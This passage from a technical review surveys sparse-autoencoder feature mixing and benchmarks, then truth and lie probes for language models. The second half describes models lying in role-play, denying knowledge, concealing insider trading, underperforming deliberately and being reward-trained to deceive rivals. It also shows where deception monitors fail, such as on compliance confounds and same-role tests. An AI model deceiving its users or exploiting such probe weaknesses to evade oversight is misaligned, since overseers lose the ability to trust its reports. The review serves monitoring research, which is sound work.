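The "difference" column, which is not in the paper, predicts the sign of the mixing in every row. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on every dog image and 0 on all others, and no latent represents leashes. The decoder direction that minimises squared error is then the mean activation of the dog images minus the mean activation of the other images. In the thousand photographs from the first section, it would be **u** + 0.8**v**, the same contaminated vector that a researcher would get from labelled data. Leashes would account for nearly half of the latent's direction, even though the latent would detect dogs perfectly.

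A higher sparsity penalty works only for the positive correlation, where some leashes appear without dogs. A latent that responds to leashes is also active on those images, which increases the penalty. In the negative case, the leash component lowers the latent's activation, so it doesn't increase the penalty.

With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features perfectly under the positive and negative correlations, even with a low penalty. This requires some examples in which one feature occurs without the other. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In that case, one latent along **u** + **v** reconstructs every image as well as two separate latents would, with a lower sparsity penalty (1.41λ per image instead of 2λ).

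Having enough latents doesn't solve the hierarchical case, where leashes appear only with dogs. The SAE tends to represent images with leashes using a single "dog with leash" latent and switch the "dog" latent off, so that one fewer latent is active. This is called feature absorption. Chanin and colleagues describe a latent for American cities that is inactive on New York and Detroit because each has its own latent. Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse as the dictionary grows. Smaller dictionaries instead have more hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error.

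The Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption by requiring its first latents to reconstruct the activation on their own. These latents form a very narrow SAE, so they hedge more. In a toy example, Chanin and colleagues found a weight that made the two effects nearly cancel, but no single weight could do this for several features with different frequencies.

### Hedging in a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers had to measure hedging indirectly. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the existing one.

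The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small 2024 language model, using 250 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then added 64 latents and trained on another 250 million tokens, and gave a copy without the new latents the same extra training. To calculate their measure, the hedging degree, they took the difference between an old latent's directions in the two versions, measured how much of it lies in the space spanned by the new latents, and subtracted the amount that lies in the space spanned by 64 random directions.

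The tested dictionaries ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was far higher at 4,096 latents and below, but no SAE reached zero, even at the largest size. In one example, a new latent responded to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links.

Random directions are a lenient baseline. A language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any change in the old ones are likely to lie along the high-variance directions, so some of the positive score may have nothing to do with hedging. Comparing against 64 latents from an unrelated part of another SAE would be a stricter test. The style-sheet example is better evidence of the mechanism, although it is only one case.

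### Too few active latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated activations from five features, each present 40% of the time, so an average of two were active. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with five latents, an average of two of them active, found all five features. When the average was limited to 1.8, the latents for the four features each included some of the feature correlated with them, even though training had started from the correct solution.

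In a larger test, with 50 features and an average of 11 active, they trained an SAE limited to five active latents and built another from the true features with the same limit. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, and the correct SAE had 4.88. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error, as is common, would discard the correct SAE. Raising the limit later in training did not fully repair the mixed latents. Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct.

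Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that about 200 latents should be active at a time for Gemma-2-2B and another small model. SAEs with about that many active latents also performed best as simple classifiers of labelled concepts. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is one reason steering with SAE latents often gives disappointing results, since a mixed latent pushes the model towards combinations that never occur in its training data. They did not test this by steering.

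### Sixteen thousand synthetic features

Five or even 50 features are too few to imitate a language model well. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore uses 16,384 known features in a 768-dimensional space. Most belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. The benchmark also adds random correlations between features. SAEs trained on it have 4,096 latents, because real SAEs are also thought to have fewer latents than the model has features.

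The best SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect its closest feature. Supervised probes averaged 0.974. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they covered the most frequent features and each had its own tuned threshold. The latents were not tuned this way and counted as active whenever they were above zero. Still, the true features were linear directions by construction, so the SAEs' errors can't be due to concepts that have no direction.

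When the researchers increased the correlations between features, most SAEs reconstructed the activations better but their F1 scores fell slightly, as expected from hedging. The researchers suggest that the effect was small because the hierarchies and the overlap between directions masked it.

A simpler explanation is that the correlations were very weak. The benchmark draws a correlated random number for each feature and activates the feature if the number exceeds a threshold. The published formula typically gives a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative, between two such numbers, and applying the thresholds weakens the correlation between the features further. In the experiment with stronger correlations, a safeguard in the formula limits the typical value to about 0.08. By comparison, dogs and leashes in the thousand photographs had a correlation of 0.8. The benchmark therefore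 provides little evidence about strong correlations outside a hierarchy.

It also gives each feature a random direction, regardless of which other features it occurs with. In a real model, related concepts may lie close together, as Klein found for opinions of food and service. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge they don't know what levels of correlation are realistic. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) takes the correlations from real text instead. It treats each common word as a known feature that is present or absent in a passage, and uses about 1.6 million passages for training.

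### A benchmark for removing spurious correlations

Most researchers compare SAEs on real language models, using a collection called SAEBench. One of these tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR), addresses co-occurrence. Researchers train a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male. They then delete the SAE latents most associated with the unwanted concept, here gender, and measure how much of the bias disappears. An SAE that separates the two concepts should score well.

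In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked this on the 16,384 synthetic features. The study compared 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one, which had the correct directions and activations for the 4,096 most common features. With the standard setting, which deletes ten latents, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one.

The scores still had a rank correlation of 0.65 with how closely the latents matched the true directions. When Chanin deleted 500 latents, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. This is probably because deleting one latent from the perfect SAE is enough to remove a concept, and the other 499 deletions remove latents for unrelated features, some of which the probe may need.

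A related test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), checks whether deleting the latents for one class, such as a profession, leaves probes for the other classes unaffected. At the standard setting, TPP scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the quality of the directions. On Gemma-2-2B, scores on both tests fell during training when many latents were deleted, as if training made the SAE worse. The most reliable test in the audit was a probe limited to a few latents, with results averaged over 113 datasets.

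These results weaken some earlier evidence, because Chanin and colleagues used both SCR and TPP in 2025 to judge their weighted Matryoshka SAEs. They could not explain why the two metrics disagreed. The audit is limited because it used only 9 to 12 synthetic pairs of concepts at a time for SCR, and because its synthetic features have the same weak correlations and random directions as before.

### Sentences with four labelled concepts

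*From Isolation to Entanglement* tests real language models on English sentences labeled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers wrote a grammar that generates the sentences and their labels, and used it to produce 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

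The main experiment repeated sentences that were both positive and about science until the two labels had a chosen correlation, from 0 to 1. SAEs and probes were then trained on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. The language models did not change, so any effect of the correlation had to come from the SAEs or probes.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) presents an SAE that learns from pairs of sentences. It is trained to reconstruct the difference between the two sentences' activations using as few latents as possible. Concepts that the sentences share cancel out, so the latents only have to represent the concepts that differ.

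The researchers scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They found the feature most correlated with each concept in the training sentences, then measured each feature's correlation with its concept in the test sentences and averaged the results.

| Method | Effect of a higher correlation in the training sentences |
|---|---|
| Probes | Stable up to 0.5, then worse, but still the best method up to 0.9 |
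| SpADE, an SAE that makes weaker assumptions about the shape of concepts | Stable up to 0.5, then worse |
| Sparse shift autoencoders | Stable even at the highest setting, labelled 1.0 |

The paper therefore recommends supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for. Sparse shift autoencoders were the best or nearly the best of the SAEs.

Their stability at a correlation of 1 is surprising, because no method can tell apart two labels that always agree. The appendix may explain this, as it describes sampling sentiment evenly for all domains other than science. If that was also true at the highest setting, the training data still contained positive sentences about news and fantasy, and the correlation between the two labels would be only about 0.58 even if every science sentence were positive. The MCC also averages over all four concepts, two of which, voice and tense,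 were not involved in the correlation.

### What the disentanglement scores miss

Correlated test data can make an MCC misleadingly high. For example, two features might each respond to their own concept with a strength of 1 and to the other concept with a strength of 0.6. If the concepts are independent, each feature has a correlation of 0.86 with its own concept. If the concepts have a correlation of 0.8, this rises to 0.97, although the features are as mixed as before. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) proved that the MCC of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the correlation between the true factors approaches 1.

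*From Isolation to Entanglement* avoids this error by using test sentences in which the concepts are uncorrelated. It also reports the DCI disentanglement score, which Roth and colleagues used for image models, and three related scores:

- Completeness is high if each concept depends on only one feature.
- Informativeness is high if the features together predict the concepts accurately.
- Explicitness is high if a simple predictor is enough.

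The SAEs scored high on every measure except completeness. Most features seemed to respond to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten features to reach its full performance.

The high disentanglement scores are weaker evidence of separation than they look, because the SAEs had far more features than there were concepts, and extra features can raise the score. In one test by Joshi and colleagues, the score of a representation that mixed the factors rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of features grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. Their representations were artificial and their factors continuous, so the figures may not carry over to SAEs and sentences.

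### Steering changes unrelated concepts

If each feature represented a single concept, steering with it should change that concept and leave the others alone. To test this, the researchers found the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as "science", and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every value changed.

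They define a feature's selectivity as the size of its effect on the target, divided by the total size of its effects on the values of the other three concepts. A score of 1 means the feature moved the target as much as it moved the other three values combined. The table gives the average selectivity for two levels of correlation between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data.

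| SAE | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unrelated values together moved about 3.4 times as far as the target. Each target has seven to nine unrelated values, so each moved roughly 40% as far as the target on average. A few features did much better, and the best, from a sparse shift autoencoder, scored 1.29.

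The correlation had no consistent effect on selectivity, which was higher at 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons. At 0.1, the SAEs had little co-occurrence to learn from, because two values were only weakly correlated and the other concepts were not correlated at all. Steering still changed concepts unrelated to the target.

Steering with two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so the side effects do not come from features interacting. Choosing features by their estimated influence on the output, instead of by correlation, gave slightly lower selectivity.

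Alternatively, the SAEs may have recovered the concepts only as linear mixtures. They could still score high on informativeness and explicitness, because a predictor that uses all the features can undo the mixing. Steering with a single feature does not undo it, and the paper on sparse shift autoencoders shows that each steering vector can then change every concept.

The side effects could also come from the language model. Its training data contained natural correlations that the experiment did not control, and later layers may turn a change in one concept into changes in others. Steering at five times the highest normal activation may also push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text. The published steering scores cover only SAEs, so they don't show whether a probe's direction would have fewer side effects.

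Removing the correlation from an SAE's training data therefore does not guarantee steering without side effects. And if steering with a "dog" latent makes a model write about leashes, that alone does not show that dogs and leashes were correlated in the data used to find the latent.

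## Truth and lie probes in language models

Researchers also build probes to detect whether a language model's statement is true or whether the model is lying. A reliable probe would help people monitor AI systems because it could expose lies that look plausible. But truth co-occurs with other properties of an answer, such as following instructions, and these are harder to notice than a leash in a photograph.

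Most of this research defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so researchers take them to be whatever the model consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

### Why true answers are usually likely and obedient

Developers train chat models to be honest, so the true answer to a question is often the one the model is most likely to give. It is usually also the obedient answer, since most people who ask a question want the truth. A probe trained on ordinary true and false answers could therefore score well by detecting truth, likelihood, obedience or some mixture of them.

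*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) measured the link between honesty and likelihood by comparing models' honest answers with false answers the models gave while playing a role. The honest answer was more likely in 83.1% of pairs, averaged over 15 roles.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), an early paper on truth probes, had already considered text likelihood as a confound. It trained probes on short statements about subjects such as city locations and Spanish vocabulary, and tested them on statements that included negations. In two sets of negated statements, truth had correlations of −0.63 and −0.89 with the log probability that Llama-2-70B gave the text, so a probe for likely text would have ranked most of these statements backwards, with false ones above true ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested wording as a confound by training a classifier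 on the text alone. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the classifier had 50% accuracy on negated translations, compared with 96% and 99% for truth probes on two models.

Those probes had therefore learned more than likelihood or surface wording. But the statements included no instructions to obey or disobey, so they could not show whether the probes detected truth or obedience. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) adds that a probe might detect other correlates of truth in a model's training data, such as what people commonly believe.

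### Negation and the choice of layer

Negated statements can also reverse a truth probe completely. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0.

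A detector of whether the city and country belong together would behave this way. It would give a high score to both the true sentence "Paris is in France" and the false sentence "Paris is not in France".

In the middle layers, the same training data produced probes that worked on both affirmative and negated statements. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along a direction that stays the same. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.10 at layer 7, and about 0.33 each at layer 12. By the middle layers, the direction that stays the same had the larger share. The probes' failure in early layers therefore seems to come largely from the model, which has not yet separated truth from negation at that depth.

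### True and false answers in the same role

The dataset by von Klinski and colleagues contains 8,916 answers from the language models Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, first as a helpful assistant and then in one of 15 roles with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) assigned the role each time.

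In these conversations, the system prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a role prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which both answers followed the role prompt. A probe had to distinguish a flat-earther's false answer from a true answer inserted into the same conversation. The true answer was unlikely and went against the role prompt.

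On Llama, the AUROC of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of the probe from *Did you lie?* (2026) fell from 0.901 to 0.328. This probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply when someone asks whether its last message was a lie. In its developers' tests, it had a median balanced accuracy of 82% on a varied set of deceptions.

The probes' scores might have fallen because the model would not have written the inserted answer. To check this, the researchers placed both answers after the helpful-assistant prompt. The two probes then scored 0.819 and 0.991, so inserted text alone does not explain the fall.

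Whether these are failures depends partly on the definition of a lie. A flat-earther who says the Earth is flat is sincere, and a probe that follows the role's beliefs would correctly classify the statement as honest. The study instead counts anything that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs as a lie, because the user receives the same false information either way.

### Setting truth against three confounds

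The same-role test changes several things at once, so the researchers built three more datasets, each of which opposes truth to one suspected confound.

To test likelihood, the researchers wrote a quiz in which false answers earned points. After 16 rounds of mostly false answers, the model was more likely to answer the next question falsely, and the lie was the more likely answer in every test pair. To test a role's beliefs, they told the model to play a character who privately believed something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but might or might not say so. To test compliance, they asked for a sum in square brackets and compared a correct answer in parentheses with a wrong one in square brackets. Other examples required parentheses, so a probe could not succeed by recognising one type of bracket.

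The table gives AUROCs on Llama for five earlier probes and the researchers' own.

| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same role | Likelihood | Role's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
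| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe, including disobedient true answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On Llama, every earlier probe but one scored below 0.5 on compliance. The exception scored 0.956, but its scores were reversed on the original prompts, with an AUROC of 0.196. The two probes in the table that stayed stable in the same-role test were trained on data in which the prompt did not predict the label. They still failed on compliance, so removing that cue was not enough.

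The likelihood test may be too easy. Each question in the quiz came with its correct answer, labelled as a factual assessment, so a probe could score 1.000 by checking whether the reply agreed with the text just before it. A perfect score shows that the probe was not following likelihood, but not that it would detect a lie when the correct answer isn't supplied.

The same training data can also produce different confounds in different models. The probe trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt had a compliance score of 0.032 on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. On Gemma 4, more than half of the earlier probes scored above 0.5. Passing the test on one model is therefore little assurance of passing it on another.

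### A probe trained on disobedient answers

The new probe was trained on simple facts in three formats. In the first two, the user asks for a fact and the reply is a true or false statement, either affirmative or negated. In the third, the system prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly. For example, the prompt tells the model to always say "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both "Yes" and "No" as replies, with "Yes" labelled as true. Of the total probability the model assigns to the two replies, over 99% goes to the false one that follows the instruction.

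The three formats have equal weight. When the user asks for a fact, the true statement is also the obedient one, so truth and obedience still agree in two thirds of the training data, a correlation of 0.33. The probe passed the compliance test anyway, probably because truth is easy to read for such simple facts and using obedience as well would help little. Similarly, in the earlier least-squares example, the leash got no weight when the dog signal was free of noise.

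A perfect score on compliance is unsurprising for a probe trained on disobedient true answers, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The same-role result of 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained no such roles. However, much of that improvement came from reading the activation at the token that ends the message instead of at the end of the statement. That change raised an older fact probe's score from 0.607 to 0.898 in the same-role test. Adding the disobedient answers later raised the score from 0.885 to 0.975.

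The new probe did worst on fictional characters, with a same-role AUROC of 0.693 for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books on Gemma 3. Averaged over all roles on that model, it scored 0.900, slightly below the 0.934 of the probe trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt.

Results from Gemma 4 suggest that the list of confounds is incomplete. Its "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on the original prompts and at least 0.990 on all three confound tests, but only 0.171 in the same-role test. Perhaps a model playing a flat-earther treats a true answer as a lie when asked about it. The belief test might miss this because its prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with the character's private belief, so a true answer does not break the role. The study did not test this explanation.

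### When the lie and the honest answer use the same words

Wording can also be a confound. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by language models, includes cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown that it knows. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that probes trained on other lies tended to score these denials as more truthful than honest answers. A standard linear probe had AUROCs of 0.14 and 0.13 at two depths of a Mistral model. A probe trained on half of the data for these cases reached 0.94 and 0.95 on the other half.

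The second pair of scores seems to show that the model represents these lies clearly, but such a probe might only recognise denials. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, counted them for Llama 3.3 70B. Of its 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge (89.9%), compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest answers (6.75%). A detector that checked only whether the reply was a denial would have an AUROC of

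(0.899 + 0.9325) / 2 = 0.916.

They therefore compared replies with identical wording, "I do not know the answer." Of these replies, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They used this comparison to test an idea from *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026). A researcher has the model play deceptive and honest characters and takes the difference between the two groups' mean activations, instead of labelling lies. Mahadik and Skapars had found that directions obtained this way helped probes transfer between datasets in two small Llama models.

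On the identical sentences, three of these role-play directions had AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.721, but 2.5% of random directions scored 0.733 or more. Random directions could score this high because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so their activations differed in many ways unrelated to lying. An AUROC of 0.5, the score expected from guessing, is therefore too lenient a baseline for these directions.

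Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction for knowledge by comparing questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denial after each question. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical sentences. It also beat the random directions on Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The questions remain a possible confound, because a text classifier could tell answerable from unanswerable questions 95% of the time.

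### Two labels that never disagree

In the examples so far, mismatched cases existed and researchers could look for them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines what happens when the data used to fit a probe contain no such cases. The model plays a game in which the system prompt gives it a secret value, 0 or 1. It should report that value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival.

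| Who asks | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for the secret value using only conversations with allies. In each conversation, the prescribed answer has the same label as the secret value, so fitting a probe for the prescribed answer would produce the same weights. The fitting data therefore give no reason to call it a probe for one rather than the other.

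In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites. Reversing the labels swaps the positive and negative examples, which turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x. For this one probe, therefore,

AUROC for the secret value + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

Because the truth labels and the prescribed-answer labels are opposites, a probe that scores 0.1 for truth scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer, whatever the model represents.

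Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it gave every rival a false answer. At the last layer, probes fitted on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value in conversations with rivals. Probes fitted on a mixture of both scored 1.000 on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still read the value, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth.

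Such a probe cannot be a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the asker's identity. A positive weight on the prescribed answer would rank the secret values correctly for allies but backwards for rivals, and a negative weight would do the reverse.

The mixed probes had 700 training examples instead of roughly 350, and the 700 included labelled conversations with rivals. Jayabahu did not compare datasets of equal size, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The secret value also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it.

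In a variant, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, Jayabahu could not train a model to lie reliably in this version. In one run, a model instructed to deceive rivals did so only 54.5% of the time.

The equation also does not determine which label a probe will follow. Two other models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the secret value, and their ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Within a single model, the result can depend on the data used to fit the probe. Jayabahu tried 14 system prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and fitted a new ally-only probe for each. These probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 for truth with rivals, while one probe fitted on a separate reference prompt scored from 0.875 to 1.000 across all 14 prompts.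 On one prompt, both the new probe and the reference probe were perfect with allies, but with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the choice of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance.

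*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that probes could predict a model's "True" or "False" output under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. The paper concludes that the model preserves the facts even when it deceives. That may be correct, but a model that obeys an instruction to lie outputs the opposite of the truth, so accuracy alone under that instruction can't show whether a probe detects the facts or the planned answer.

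### Whether there is one truth direction

When a probe fails on a new kind of lie, it may have learned a confound, or the model may have no general representation of truth. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) raised the first possibility, that probes trained on one or a few datasets may fit spurious features. Two later papers appear to reach opposite conclusions.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven tasks, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Most probes did much worse on other tasks, although probes for similar tasks, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions, transferred. When the researchers trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, performance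 still fell substantially, and no weighted sum of the other six probes matched the one trained on the target task.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The probes failed on sycophantic lies (AUROCs of about 0.55), in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and also when the user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that training on one dataset can miss the general ones.

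The disagreement is partly about what "truth" means. Azizian and colleagues studied the model's own mistakes, and a model that gets a sum wrong may have no internal sign that the answer is false. Ying and colleagues mostly used statements that the model could be expected to classify correctly as true or false. In the pretend-dishonest case, they count a true statement as the lie because it goes against what the user expects, so a probe for literal truth should fail by that standard.

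The results of Poulis and colleagues fit this explanation. Their probes transferred well between simple factual statements but not to counting or arithmetic with several steps. A probe trained on claims about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on claims that required counting among five cities, although a probe trained on those harder claims reached 0.82.

Low cosine similarity is also weaker evidence for separate directions than it seems. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along two others. Probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of only 0.1, but they rank almost every example the same way because the last two axes barely vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

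**w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₂ / √(**w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₁ × **w**₂ᵀΣ**w**₂).

In the example, this measure gives 0.999. Across their pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since the probe trained on the test domain was nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlated closely with its scores had to do well too. The result explains why low cosines can mislead, but it does not cast doubt on the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

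The success of joint training is also ambiguous, because it doesn't require a shared truth direction. If truth lies along **u** in one domain and along **v** in another, a probe for **u** + **v** can work in both, as long as activations vary little along each direction in the other domain. Azizian and colleagues found that training on all seven tasks together worked about as well as summing the seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction may be such a combination. In their steering tests, most specific directions slightly strengthened a model's preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly weakened it. The transfer among their five kinds of truth is harder to explain as a sum, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind.

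*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) gives further evidence that a probe can miss a signal that transfers. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on reports that concealed insider trading, where its AUROC was 0.706. Limiting the probe to about 15 of the main directions of variation in its training activations raised the AUROC to 0.929. That figure is an upper limit, because they chose the directions using labelled insider-trading examples. When a language model chose directions from descriptions, without seeing those examples, the AUROC was 0.881. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the same method raised the AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.662.

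A general signal may still be less useful than a specific one. Natarajan and colleagues found that their best universal deception probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe after the fact for each type of deception improved it by 0.108.

The most direct way to test whether a lie probe generalizes is to train it on several kinds of lie and test it on another. On Llama 3.3 70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others. Training on all the datasets except the one under test raised the average to 0.850, or 0.915 when denials of knowledge were excluded. The added variety helped least with lies whose wording an honest model could also have used.

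## Ways to separate concepts that occur together

Training a lie probe on several kinds of lie helps because a confound present in one dataset may be absent from another. Researchers who suspect a particular confound, such as the leash, can deal with it more directly by changing the examples, adjusting the concept vectors afterwards, or deleting the confound from the activations.

### Rebalancing the examples

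In the thousand photographs, dogs with leashes outnumber dogs without them by nine to one. The simplest correction is to give the four combinations of dog and leash the same total weight, so each mismatched photograph (a dog without a leash, or a leash without a dog) counts nine times as much as each matched one. The difference of means is then **u**, the model's own dog direction, as it is with balanced data.

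The cost is precision, because 100 photographs now carry half of the weight. The effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,800² / 9,000 = 360,

so the result is about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted photographs. Throwing away matched photographs until each combination has 50 would leave only 200.

A regression uses the same labels without weighting. It models each activation as a constant vector, plus one vector if there is a dog and another if there is a leash, and estimates them all together. If **d** = **u** + 0.8**v** and **l** = **v** + 0.8**u** are the two contaminated vectors, the regression's dog vector is

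(**d** − 0.8**l**) / (1 − 0.8²) = **u**.

Its estimate is also as precise as one made from 360 photographs. The regression is more useful when there are many concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, too many for the photographs to cover, but a regression has to estimate only eleven vectors. However, it assumes that a leash changes the activation by the same amount whether or not a dog is present.

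Both methods correct only for concepts that someone has labelled, and weighting can introduce a new confound. Suppose 40 of the 50 dogs without leashes are lying on a sofa, none of the dogs with leashes are, and 10% of the other images show a sofa. Before weighting, sofas appear in 8% of dog images and 10% of the rest, so they barely affect the dog vector. Weighting raises the 8% to 40%, and the dog vector becomes **u** plus 0.3 times the sofa direction. Weighting also has no effect on a maximum-margin probe when the classes are separable.

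### Pairs that differ in one concept

Researchers who use paired examples don't have to list the concepts that occur with the one they are studying. If two photographs show the same scene with and without a dog, subtracting one photograph's activations from the other's cancels the contributions of the leash, the sofa and everything else they share.

Pairs that differ in only one concept are much easier to make in text than in images. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width, and that one can rarely match all such properties across two images. In the sentence "the dog pulled at its leash", a writer can replace "dog" with "cat" without changing any other word. But the new sentence is less likely, so the pair differs in likelihood as well as in animal. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses such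 pairs to study language models and acknowledges that they may not isolate a single concept.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* builds approximate pairs of images. It takes equal numbers of images for each of two values of a concept and matches each image with one value to an image with the other, minimizing the total distance between paired images' activations. This assumes that images with similar activations also agree on the other concepts.

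Matching does not change the average difference over all the pairs. Every image appears exactly once, so this average equals the difference of means however the images are paired. In the thousand photographs, the closest matching would pair 50 dogs with leashes with the 50 leashes without dogs, and the 50 dogs without leashes with 50 images showing neither. The remaining 400 dogs with leashes would have to be paired with images showing neither, and the average would still be **u** + 0.8**v**. Averaging only the 100 close pairs gives **u**, so the benefit comes from discarding bad matches, which leaves far fewer examples.

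### Making the vectors orthogonal

Erogullari and colleagues leave the data alone and push the concept vectors apart. They start from the pattern vectors described earlier and minimise

L = L_pattern + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

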